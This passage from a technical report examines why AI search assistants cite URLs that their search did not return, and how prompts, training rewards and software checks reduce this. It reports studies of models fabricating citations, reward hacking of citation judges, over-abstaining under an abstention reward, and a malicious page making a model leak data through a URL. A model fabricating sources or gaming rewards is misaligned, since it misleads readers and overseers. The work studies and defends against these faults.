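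If the software always picks the most likely token, the model copies the returned URL every time in the 28% case and substitutes the remembered one every time in the 64% case. Some products discard the least likely tokens before sampling, which would also remove mainly the rare substitutions. The remaining substitutions are those where the model assigns a high probability to the remembered page.

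### The nearest experiment

No published study seems to have tested an instruction to cite only returned URLs. The closest is an experiment by Amani and colleagues on three OpenAI models. They took the web search instructions from system prompts that outsiders had reverse-engineered and put online, converted them to a common format, and gave each model's instructions to the others. The table shows how many of the same 1,000 prompts each model searched for under each set of instructions.

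| Instructions written for | Searches by o4-mini | Searches by GPT-4.1-mini | Searches by GPT-5.3-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 478 | 407 | 140 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 640 | 417 | 145 |
| o4-mini | 634 | 440 | 169 |

Swapping instructions between o4-mini and GPT-5.3-chat changed o4-mini's odds of searching by a factor of 1.9 and GPT-5.3-chat's by a factor of 1.25. The difference between the models was much larger. Given the same instructions, o4-mini's odds of searching were 5.6 to 10.5 times GPT-5.3-chat's.

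The same text also affected models differently. GPT-5.3-chat's instructions cut o4-mini's searches by 156 but GPT-4.1-mini's by only 10. An operator therefore can't assume that a citation rule that works on one model will work on another, or on the next version of the same model.

Search instructions mostly describe situations that call for judgment, whereas a ban on remembered URLs is a simple rule that a model might follow more reliably. How much instructions change searching is therefore weak evidence of how much they change citations.

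Users report that such rules fail. In *Hallucinated URLs + Fake Article Titles in Web Mode Despite Verification Requests*, a post on OpenAI's forum, Dave Young says he told GPT-4o to give only links it had verified. The model cited a study in a "Stanford Journal of AI Research" that he says doesn't exist, at an address that doesn't exist either. Like mjmak's complaint about Gemini, this is an anecdote. Young doesn't include a log, so readers can't tell whether the model searched at all, and he doesn't say how often the instruction worked.

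### Rules that pull in opposite directions

A system prompt may also tell the model to prefer authoritative sources. When the search has returned only blogs, that instruction works against the citation rule by making the model more likely to cite a page it remembers instead. If the preference for authority multiplies the odds of substitution by 5 and the citation rule divides them by 10.5, together they divide the odds by only 2.1. An 80% chance of substitution then falls to 66%, rather than the 28% it would reach with the citation rule alone.

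No study covered here tested this conflict, but Zhao, Tang and Qian (*Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, 2026) tested other restrictions on sources. They gave 144 research questions to four models that had no search tool, and asked for a paragraph with references in response to each. One version of the prompt limited the publication years. Another combined that limit with a request for a broader survey and an instruction not to claim access to memorised training documents. The researchers then searched two scholarly databases for each reference.

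| Model | References found, basic prompt | References found, year limit | References outside the year limit | References found, all restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1% | 11.9% | 1.5% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 9.0% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.6% | 0.8% |

The models almost always stayed within the year limit, but few of their references matched a real publication. A model can easily write a reference with a permitted year, whether or not the paper exists. The limits covered recent years, which the models had probably learned less about, so the decline in matches doesn't show that every extra restriction does harm. When the researchers asked only for the broader survey, Claude's share of matched references rose to 47.5%.

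The instruction about memorised documents, used alone, is closer to a ban on remembered URLs. It barely changed the share of references that could be found for Claude and Qwen, and slightly lowered it for the other two models. But the models supplied fewer DOIs, the permanent identifiers used to look up papers, which made some references harder to check. The drop was largest for LLaMA. A ban on remembered URLs might similarly change how a model presents its sources without changing where they come from.

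An unmatched reference may be real. When Zhao and colleagues checked 35 uncertain cases by hand, 16 were fabricated, 4 were real, and 15 remained uncertain. The models were older and worked without search, so the percentages don't apply to current search assistants. The nearest equivalent for URLs is the quota for authoritative outlets in OpenAI's citation guide.

### Pressure to cite when the search finds little

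Asking a model for sources can make the problem worse if it has none. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, gave 12 open models 900 questions about US court cases, scientific papers and medical research. A third of the questions concerned well-known works, a third concerned obscure ones, and a third had no correct citation. The models had no search tool, so they had to cite from memory or not at all.

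Nine of the models had been through post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. With a neutral prompt, an estimated 34% of their answers contained at least one fabricated citation. The figure rose to 74% when the prompt asked for at least two citations. It was 45% when the prompt asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources, so length explains only part of the increase.

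Some of the rise occurs because Naboulsi counted an answer as fabricated if it had even one fabricated citation, and the models wrote more citations when asked for them. Adjusting for the number of citations made the effect much smaller but didn't remove it. The estimate also depends on how thoroughly the citations were checked. It rose from 57% to 74% after a language model with web search re-examined citations that the databases had wrongly accepted.

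*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of ten commercial models that included a condition with no request for citations, likewise concludes that prompts seem to induce made-up citations. Neither study measures URL substitution, because neither involves a choice between remembered and returned pages. But a model whose search has returned nothing useful is in much the same position as one without search. If the prompt requires a link for every claim, the model can comply only by citing an irrelevant page or writing an address from memory.

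Allowing a model not to cite relieves some of this pressure. In one prompt, Naboulsi told the models that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. Across all 12 models, the share of answers with any citation fell from 68% to 32%. That is a large effect for one added instruction, and it supports letting a model leave a claim without a link, as the draft instruction does.

### Distance from the instruction

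A rule at the start of a conversation may also have less effect after many searches. In the donated conversations, ChatGPT's searches returned about 43 URLs per user prompt, and a deep research agent may read whole pages as well. An attention head divides a fixed total of attention among the earlier tokens, so a citation rule of 60 tokens shares that total with perhaps 100,000 tokens of page text, much of it containing links.

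Long contexts could plausibly weaken a model's citation habits, but there is no direct evidence for this here. It could explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's higher rate of apparently fabricated URLs in deep research, but deep research also involves more steps, more links and different software. In the test by Onweller and colleagues, more tool calls meant fewer supported claims, yet nearly all the links still worked.

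Google advises putting prohibitions at the end of a prompt, which suggests that its developers have seen position affect whether a model follows them. An operator could test this by keeping the question and search results fixed and varying only the amount of irrelevant text between the answer and the rule against citing URLs the search did not return. If the model broke the rule more often as the distance grew, repeating the rule just before the model writes its answer should help.

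In systems with several agents, an operator might give the rule against citing URLs from memory to the agent that writes the report but not to the agents that take notes. If a note-taking agent then records a URL from memory, it looks to the writing agent like one the search tool returned, and the writing agent can copy it without breaking the rule.

### Telling a recalled address from a read one

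To follow the instruction "Never write a URL from memory", a model must in effect distinguish a URL that appears in the conversation from one it learned in training. It has the information to do this, because every URL the search tool returned is in the text before the answer. But the model can write a familiar URL without checking that text, and the URL itself doesn't show where it came from.

Naboulsi tested a related distinction, between real and fabricated citations, in Tülu-3-8B, one of the smaller models in the study. The test used a probe, a simple classifier, trained on the model's internal activity as it processed 2,294 citations. The probe then scored 2,293 other citations from different questions. Given one fabricated and one real citation, its scores would correctly pick out the fabricated one 88.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A second probe, trained on general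 true and false statements, did no better than chance.

The model's activity therefore contained information about which citations were fabricated, but the model may not be able to use this information to stop itself or to label a citation as doubtful. The result also doesn't show whether a model's activity contains similar information about URL substitution, because the real and fabricated citations both came from memory. Such a probe might classify a correctly remembered Wikipedia address as a real citation. A suitable test would train a probe to distinguish addresses that a model had copied from search results from those it had recalled, with equal numbers of working links in each group.

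Even an explicit warning doesn't always help. Rao and colleagues found that a small model, GPT-5-nano, kept proposing URLs that a checking tool had already flagged. The evidence against each URL was in the conversation, but the model failed to act on it.

### Does training change the prior?

Training changes the scores, so it could make a model less likely to cite from memory even without an instruction. It can also have the opposite effect. For questions about obscure works, Naboulsi estimates that the share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after its final stage.

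Much of that rise comes from models citing sources more often. In one model family, OLMo-2, only 5.3% of answers included a citation before post-training, compared with 76% afterwards. Most of the increase in fabrication appeared during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers. The later stages, which reward preferred or correct answers, added less. One possible explanation is that the examples teach a model what a well-sourced answer looks like without teaching it to check the sources.

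Many search agents then go through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task repeatedly and training makes higher-reward attempts more likely. Often the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Khan and Bhuyan compared three such agents with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model all three started from. They used their planting method, which adds words from the answer to a passage and counts how often a citation moves to that passage.

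| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

No agent was clearly better than the base model. The only statistically significant difference was R-Search's higher rate on RAGTruth, and it wasn't significant under the researchers' two alternative measures. They attribute the lack of clear improvement to training, which gave an agent the full reward for a correct answer whichever passage it cited, and so gave it no reason to cite more carefully.

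The study could easily have missed a modest improvement. It had an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 7 percentage points, which is half the base model's rate on Natural Questions. On RAGTruth, the base model's rate was only 2.9%, so an improvement that large was impossible. The agents had also been trained to search, but in the study they had to answer from five supplied passages. And the study didn't include a model trained on the same data by other means, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

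A model's behaviour can change when the training reward covers it. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) added rewards for reasoning that follows from the retrieved information and for answers that follow from the reasoning. Compared with a similar version of Search-R1, its agent scored about 14% higher on the first measure and 7.7% higher on the second, and its answers were also more accurate. Neither measure covers the sources the agent cites, but the result suggests that rewarding faithful citation needn't make the answers worse.

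### Rewarding the citation itself

The most direct reward for avoiding out-of-set URLs resembles the grounding rate. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains deep research agents, gives each retrieved snippet an identifier. Part of its reward is the share of cited identifiers that match a stored snippet:

format reward = distinct cited identifiers found in the store ÷ all distinct cited identifiers

An answer with 12 different citations, 9 of them valid, would score 0.75. An answer without citations scores zero. An agent could get a perfect score by citing one valid snippet and leaving every other claim uncited, so the full reward also includes recall and precision. For recall, a language model judges whether the cited snippets support each claim and whether any uncited claim needed a source. For precision, it judges whether the cited snippets are relevant.

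Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, reward agents for supporting each step of a complex answer. Before training, a language model splits the question into simple statements with blanks for the names that the agent must find. After each attempt, software extracts the URLs from the answer and collects whatever text the agent received from those pages. A judge model then checks three things for each statement:

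1. The answer names everything that belongs in the blanks.
2. The collected text supports the completed statement.
3. The statement connects to the final answer, directly or through other supported statements.

The score is the share of statements that pass, scaled so that the best attempt at the same question gets 1. It then enters the total reward:

reward = 0.7 × correct + 0.3 × correct × scaled score

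"Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with no supported statements therefore gets 0.7, and a wrong answer gets 0 however good its citations are.

A URL that the search tool did not return contributes no text, so the agent earns no credit for a claim that relies on it alone. But the agent can open pages directly, so it could earn credit for a remembered URL by opening the page before citing it. This reward would encourage that behavior, which is the compromise suggested earlier between strict and permissive citation rules.

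The reward has two gaps, however. It pools the text from all the cited pages, so attaching a citation to the wrong claim doesn't lower an agent's score. It also has no separate penalty for out-of-set URLs, so an agent that has already supported its claims can add a link from memory without losing any reward. The scoring does extract at most 20 URLs from an answer, to prevent an agent from raising its score by citing a huge number of pages.

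Agents trained with this reward gave more correct answers than those trained on correctness alone. On BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts, a 30-billion-parameter model with a 128,000-token context scored 24.8% with this reward, compared with 18.9% without it. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 17.5%, compared with 14.7%. These scores measure only the answers, so they don't show whether the agents cited fewer pages from memory.

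How a reward weighs its parts also matters. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) weights the judged quality of the citations' support at 0.6 and their structure at 0.4. If each part ranges from 0 to 1, perfectly formed citations that support nothing would still score 0.4. A reward based on appearance alone would be worse. Naboulsi trained a judge model to tell post-trained answers from earlier ones using only surface features of the citations, and it preferred the post-trained answer in 86% of new pairs, mainly because that answer had more citations. An agent could get a high score from such a judge by inventing sources.

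A different approach is to train the agent to choose only from sources it has retrieved. *ATTRICITE* (2026) gives a 4-billion-parameter model a passage from a paper with one citation removed. The model searches for the paper the author originally cited and must choose from the papers it retrieves. This rules out nonexistent papers, so training can focus on choosing well among real ones. But the author's choice is an imperfect standard, because another paper may support the passage equally well. When the model is not limited to retrieved papers, training it to predict what authors usually cite might even make it more likely to cite the typical source.

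Khan and Bhuyan propose turning their planting method into a penalty. During training, software would add words from the model's answer to a passage it hadn't cited, run the model again, and lower the reward if the citation moved. The penalty needs no judge model, but they haven't tried it. Since their method always adds the words at the end of a passage, a model might learn to ignore the ends of passages instead of citing the source it used. Adding the words at random positions would make that shortcut harder to learn.

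Rewarding a model for admitting ignorance can make it decline to answer too often. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained search agents that earned 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount for declining. Agents that started reinforcement learning without first being trained on examples declined 99.9% of the time when the reward for declining was just 0.05. That small reward was certain, and it was easier to get than a correct answer after several searches.

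The researchers got better results when they based the reward for declining to answer on how often the model could already answer each question, and lowered it when the model declined too often. In agents that had first learned from examples, wrong answers fell from 44% to 28% of the total, while correct ones fell only from 55% to 53%. A reward for leaving unsupported claims uncited would need similar care, or the agent might learn to stop citing sources.

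Even a well-designed reward becomes less informative as substitution becomes rarer. Several of these projects use GRPO, which compares a group of attempts at the same question. If no attempt in the group contains an out-of-set URL, the comparison provides no information about avoiding one. In groups of eight attempts with four citations each, lowering the rate of out-of-set URLs from 5% of citations to 0.5% would reduce the share of groups containing at least one from 81% to 15%.

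Trainers could compensate by choosing questions where the model strongly favours a remembered page. If each answer contained one citation with a 28% chance of substitution, about 92% of groups would include at least one substitution. Such questions would also target the cases where instructions work least well.

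## Restricting and checking URLs in software

Instructions and training make a model less likely to cite URLs that its search tool did not return, but software can rule them out in the parts of an answer that it controls. It can insert the URLs itself, limit which URLs the model can write, or check each URL before the reader sees the answer.

### Result identifiers

A result identifier is a short label, such as [3], that the model writes in place of a URL. In the refrigerant example, the software would number the three search results, show the model their titles and excerpts, and keep a table that pairs each number with its URL. The model would write "Supermarkets have until January 2029 [1]", and the software would turn [1] into a link to the magazine's article.

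If the model writes [4] when there are only three results, the software has no URL to insert. It should delete the label or ask the model to try again. With that rule, every link the software creates goes to a URL that the search tool returned.

The model can still write [2] instead of [1]. The link then opens a general piece on supermarket cooling that doesn't give the deadline, and the software can't detect the error because [2] is a valid label. Errors might be easier to detect if the labels were made of words, such as `refrigerant-deadline`. If the model paraphrased a label, the new one would probably match nothing in the table, whereas a wrong digit usually matches another result.

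Each label must also refer to only one page. If the numbering restarts with every search, [3] can refer to several pages in one conversation. OpenAI's suggested label, turn0url1, appears to avoid this by including the turn. Agents working on the same report need to share one table of labels. Labels can also be confused with text copied from a page. Wikipedia marks its footnotes with bracketed numbers, so a model that copies a sentence from an article may copy a [3] with it, which the software would link to the third search result. Putting an unusual marker around the real labels prevents this.

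None of this stops the model from typing a URL into its prose. A developer can make typed URLs easier to catch by withholding the returned URLs and giving the model only each page's site name, title and date. Any URL in the answer must then come from the text of a page, the user or the model's memory, and the software can delete any that don't appear in the conversation.

### Structured citations

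With structured citations, the provider's interface returns the sources as data alongside the text, so the developer doesn't have to build a table of labels. Each of the three main providers does this differently.

Anthropic's *Citations*, a guide to citing documents that a developer supplies, describes the process in most detail. Software splits each document into sentences. Claude writes its citations in a standard format, which software converts into a document number, a position and the quoted text. The guide's example document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." For the answer "green", the interface returns the document's number, the first sentence and its position, characters 0 to 20.

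Because software copies the quotation from the document, Claude can't alter it. Willison compares this to Deterministic Quoting, a method by the developer Matt Yeung that also copies quotations from the source. He notes that it is hard to build without support from the provider.

The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Citations* describes Claude's citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". Anthropic doesn't guarantee that Claude will make a citation, however, and warns that a developer who asks for a list of fields, such as the color of the grass and the color of the sky, may not get a citation for each.

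Developers with their own search engine can use the same system by returning each result to Claude in a block with a title, the text and a source. Anthropic says the source can be a URL or another identifier.

The system works less well when the developer needs the answer as JSON, a format that other programs can read. As of May 2026, Anthropic rejected requests that combined citations on supplied documents with its feature for enforcing a JSON format. The November version advises against prompts that ask for only JSON, because the answer may then contain few citations or none. A developer might instead ask the model to type the URLs into the JSON, which makes substitution possible again. Rao and colleagues requested such output, JSON with numbered citations and their URLs, in their test with expert questions.

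OpenAI adds an annotation to the answer for each cited URL. According to OpenAI's interface reference, this annotation gives the positions where the citation starts and ends, which suggests that the citation is already in the text. An annotation for a file instead gives the place where the developer should insert the citation. The documentation doesn't say whether the model or the software writes the URL citation into the text, or whether the software rejects URLs that the search didn't return. But developers can check the cited URLs against the `sources` field that OpenAI also offers, which lists every URL that the model consulted.

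Google also returns Gemini's sources separately from the text, but their URLs can be redirects, so a developer has to follow them before comparing them with links in the text.

The model can still type a URL into its prose with all three interfaces. Filters that restrict a search to certain sites don't prevent this either. OpenAI lets developers allow or block up to 100 domains, but the filter applies to what the search returns. If a developer blocks Wikipedia, the model can still write a Wikipedia address from memory.

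### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding lets the model write the URL but blocks every token that can't lead to a returned one. Before the model picks a token, software sets the scores of the forbidden tokens to minus infinity, and softmax then gives them a probability of exactly zero. An instruction can't do this, because it only lowers scores by a finite amount. The software divides the probability among the remaining tokens in proportion:

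P(allowed token) = the model's probability for that token ÷ the sum of its probabilities for all allowed tokens

To know which tokens to allow, the software arranges the returned URLs in a prefix tree, where URLs share a branch for as long as they are identical. With invented addresses for the two general pieces, the tree for the refrigerant example looks like this:

```
https://
├── coldchainweekly.example/
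│   ├── news/refrigerant-deadline     [end]
│   └── guides/store-cooling          [end]
└── retailtech.example/
    └── cooling-systems               [end]
```

After `https://`, the model can write only one of two domain names. After the magazine's domain, it can write only `news/` or `guides/`, each of which has only one possible ending. It can't write the environment agency's address, because the tree has no branch for it. The end markers are needed when one returned URL is the beginning of another, because they show where the model may stop.

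Suppose the model strongly prefers the agency. For simplicity, treat each domain name as one token.

| Start of the address | Model's own probability | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| `environment-agency.example` | 70% | 0% |
| `coldchainweekly.example` | 24% | 80% |
| `retailtech.example` | 6% | 20% |

Suppose also that after the magazine's domain, the model gives 50% to `news/`, 10% to `guides/` and 40% to sections with no returned URLs. The constraint raises the first two to 83% and 17%. The model then cites the article with the deadline 67% of the time (80% × 83%). The other 33% of the time, it cites one of the two general pieces, which the search also returned but which don't support the claim.

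The constraint also slightly distorts the model's probabilities. Without it, the model would write the three complete URLs with probabilities of 12%, 2.4% and 6%, so the magazine's site accounts for 71% of the total. With the constraint, the site's share rises to 80%, because the software's first step doesn't account for how much of that branch it will later forbid. A developer can avoid the distortion by having the model score each complete URL and choosing among them, which is practical for a few dozen results.

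The tree should include a "no source" branch, because a model that has started a link must finish it even if no result fits. The link text can also mislead. If the model writes "Environment Agency" as the link text and then has to choose an address from the tree, the link names the agency but opens the magazine. Writing the address before the link text would help.

The software also has to recognise where a URL begins. If it applies the constraint only after `https://`, the model can still write `environment-agency.example/refrigerants/phase-out`, which many chat products will turn into a clickable link. The constraint therefore has to cover bare domain names too, or the product has to turn off automatic linking.

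Developers who run an open model can control its token probabilities directly. Those who use a commercial model can take a similar approach by requiring a JSON format in which the URL field accepts only values from a list of the returned URLs. The developer has to know these URLs before the answer begins, so the search must happen in an earlier request. Applying the same constraint to result identifiers is usually simpler, because the software then has to allow only the identifiers that exist.

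Rao and colleagues suggest limiting the model, as it writes, to the URLs of pages it has visited, but they leave this to future work. They cite WebGPT, an OpenAI research model, as an early precedent. It could collect references only from pages it had visited, so it could not invent a URL.

### What the designs leave open

| Fault | Result identifiers | Structured citations | Constrained decoding |
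|---|---|---|---|
| Citation with an out-of-set URL | Impossible if the software rejects unknown labels | Depends on the provider | Impossible |
| Citation of the wrong returned page | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Bare URL in the prose | Possible | Possible | Impossible only if the constraint covers the prose |
| Returned page that doesn't support the claim | Possible | Possible, but a quotation makes it easier to notice | Possible |
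| Returned page that is dead | Possible | Possible | Possible |

Even when nearly all citations come from the search results, the source next to a claim often doesn't support it. Amani and colleagues found that the citations directly after a claim supported it in 30% to 46% of cases, depending on the service. Many other claims were supported by a page cited elsewhere in the answer. In some of these cases, the model may have cited the wrong returned page, but a writer may also cite a source once for a whole paragraph, so the figures don't give an error rate.

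A constraint can also turn a substitution into a post-rationalised citation, one attached to a claim the model got elsewhere. If the model remembers the claim and its usual source but can't write that source's address, it may cite a similar-looking page that the search tool returned. An audit for out-of-set URLs would no longer flag the citation.

### Does the interface explain Claude's zero?

Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 prompts to several models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cited 6,790 URLs, all from its search results. At the 4.6% rate in the donated Claude conversations, about 310 would have come from outside those results. If citations were independent, even a 0.05% rate would produce at least one such URL in 97% of samples this size, so chance is unlikely to explain why there were none.

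Structured citations are probably one way that software restricts URLs. The researchers used Anthropic's developer interface, where citations for web search are always on. A copy of the documentation from September 2025 shows that Anthropic had this rule before it released Sonnet 4.6. The cited URL doesn't count as output tokens, though a URL typed by the model presumably would. Each citation also carries an encrypted reference that the developer must send back in later turns, which suggests that software keeps track of the source.

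This remains an inference. Anthropic explains how software converts Claude's citations of supplied documents, but its web search guide doesn't explain how the URL field gets filled. Amani and colleagues don't explain the zero either. Sonnet 4.6 may simply be better at citing than the older models in many of the donated conversations.

Separate citation data isn't enough to eliminate out-of-set citations. OpenAI and xAI offer it too, yet 8 of GPT-5.3-chat's citations and 42 of Grok-4.3's were out-of-set. The result probably depends on whether software takes the URL from the search result or from text the model wrote.

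Researchers could test this by giving Sonnet 4.6 the same prompts and search results through a plain search tool without structured citations, and asking it to type its links. If it typed URLs that the tool had not returned, the structured citation interface would be the better explanation for the original count of zero. Researchers should also search the text of the original answers for typed URLs.

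Despite the zero, 188 of the 6,790 URLs (2.8%) were dead when the researchers checked, and 121 of those had no archived copy.

### The check before publication

If the model can type URLs anywhere in its answer, software should check them before the reader sees them. It collects every URL from the text and the citation fields, normalises them, and asks two questions in this order:

1. Had the model received this URL by that point in the conversation?
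2. Does the URL open?

The membership check comes first because most of ChatGPT's out-of-set URLs were live, so a check for liveness alone would approve them. Testing membership also takes fewer resources, since the software only compares two lists and sends no requests to other sites.

The order of these checks also affects security. If a malicious web page has made the model write private data into a URL, a liveness check would send the data to the attacker by requesting that URL. Software that tests membership first can reject such URLs without requesting them.

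The membership test needs a complete list of what the model received, but some settings remove part of that list. In newer versions of Anthropic's search tool, Claude can run code that filters results before it reads them. If developers then set `response_inclusion` to "excluded", Anthropic leaves the search results out of the response. The default setting keeps them, but the list may include results that the code discarded and Claude never saw. A URL that Claude produced from memory could match one of these results and pass the test.

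Developers using OpenAI's Responses API have to request the `sources` field. The search models in OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface don't provide complete source lists, so software using them can't reliably check whether a cited URL is on the list. As in an audit, the list also needs to include URLs from user messages and opened pages.

Many chat products show an answer while the model is still writing it, so they can't check the whole answer first. They can show the text immediately and activate each link only after its URL passes the check.

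The liveness test still matters for returned URLs because search indexes contain old addresses. OpenAI lets developers limit its search tool to cached and indexed results, in which case the model may cite a page that has since disappeared. If a returned page is dead, the citation still accurately records what the model read, and the software can look for the page's new address or link to an archived copy.

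### Repairing a failed citation

When a cited URL is not among those the search tool returned, the developer can open the page and check it, replace the URL with one the tool did return, or remove the citation and qualify the claim.

Opening the page makes sense when the URL probably leads to a better source. In the refrigerant briefing, the answer can keep its link to the Wikipedia article if the article opens and gives the same figure for the warming effect. To avoid leaking data, the software can open pages only on a list of trusted sites and reject URLs with parameters.

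Replacing the URL works when a returned page supports the same claim. One of the trade articles in the briefing gives the warming figure, so the answer can cite that article instead. If the sentence includes "according to Wikipedia", the software has to have the model rewrite it, because the old wording would still credit Wikipedia.

The third option is for claims that nothing in the conversation supports, such as the briefing's sentence about fines. Deleting only the link would make the sentence look like common knowledge. The answer should either include a note that the search found no source for the claim or omit the sentence.

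Claims that no cited or returned page supports deserve extra caution. Amani and colleagues had a language model with web search rate the factuality of claims on a five-point scale. On ChatGPT, claims supported by the citation next to them averaged 3.47, compared with 2.84 for claims that no cited or returned page supported.

### Why the nearest returned URL is a poor replacement

Replacing a failed URL with the most similar returned one can attach a claim to a page that doesn't support it. Suppose the briefing's 30 results include `environment-agency.example/refrigerants/leak-checks`. Software that compares addresses would choose it to replace the dead `environment-agency.example/refrigerants/penalties`, because the two differ only at the end. The reader would then see an official page cited for a claim about fines that it doesn't contain.

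This is worse than the original fault because it hides the evidence. A reader who clicked the dead link would at least have seen that something was wrong. The new link opens, the search returned it, and it comes from the right organisation, so it passes both the membership test and the liveness test. Replacing the link also raises the grounding rate without making the answer better supported. Comparing page titles instead of URLs has the same weakness, since two pages on the same topic can make different claims.

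URL similarity is useful for finding candidate replacements, particularly when the model has miscopied a URL. If a cited URL differs from a returned one by a single digit in a long article number, the model probably meant the returned page. The software should still check that page's text against the claim before replacing the URL.

A language model can do this check, though imperfectly. In a validation by Amani and colleagues, the judge model agreed with the majority of three people on 93% of 30 sampled cases. The people agreed with one another only 78% of the time, so part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as support. Software should also record both the original URL and the repair, or later audits will underestimate how often the model substitutes URLs.

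### The urlhealth experiment

Rao and colleagues tested a simpler check that looks only at whether a URL exists. Their 83-line Python tool, urlhealth, reports a URL as live if the server returns the success code 200, applies their archive test if the server returns 404, and counts all other responses as unknown.

The researchers gave three models 435 of the expert questions from their earlier test and let them check and correct their own links over several rounds. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could search and call urlhealth in the same turn. Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't combine its search with other tools through Google's interface, so it wrote its answer first and checked the links in a separate turn.

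| | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead links without the tool | 16.0% | 6.1% | 4.9% |
| Dead links with the tool | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Links the tool couldn't classify | 19.7% | 10.3% | 20.2% |
| Median number of rounds | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Maximum number of rounds | 6 | 2 | 8 |

"Dead" in the table includes links with and without an archived copy. The researchers report reductions of 26-fold for GPT-5.1, 79-fold for Gemini and 6.4-fold for Claude. Gemini's figure depends on very few dead links. Gemini proposed 4,203 URLs in the experiment, and if its final answers contained about that many, only about three were dead.

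The unclassified links probably include more dead ones than the table's "with the tool" row shows. When the researchers used a browser to open a sample of such links from their main test, 8.5% of Claude's were dead, 11.0% of GPT-5.1's and 13.5% of Gemini's. At those rates, the total share of dead links with the tool would be about 2.5% for Claude, 2.8% for GPT-5.1 and 1.5% for Gemini. The rates without the tool would also rise, so the tool would still reduce dead links, but by far less than 79-fold.

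The rates with and without the tool may also not be comparable. The rates without it probably come from the main test, which counted search results, while the rates with it describe links that the models cited. GPT-5.1 averaged 46.4 URLs per question in the main test but 11.1 in the experiment, while Gemini averaged 10.7 and 9.7. Part of GPT-5.1's large improvement could therefore come from leaving out search results that it would never have cited. A control group that cited sources without using urlhealth would show how much the tool contributed.

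The tool also depends on the model to act on its reports. In a preliminary run with GPT-5-nano, 48 apparently hallucinated URLs persisted through up to 14 rounds of correction, and 7.5% of the links in the final answers were not live. The model called the tool but kept proposing URLs the tool had already flagged. A developer can avoid this by having software enforce the result, for example by deleting any link that still fails after two rounds of correction.

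Even with perfect enforcement, urlhealth wouldn't detect most URL substitution, because a live URL passes whether or not the search returned it. It could also encourage substitution, since a model that has to replace a dead link can pass the check by writing a well-known Wikipedia address from memory. Rao and colleagues didn't compare the corrected links with the search results, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happened. If developers also gave urlhealth the list of returned URLs, it could report "live but not returned" as a separate result, and the software could send those citations for repair.
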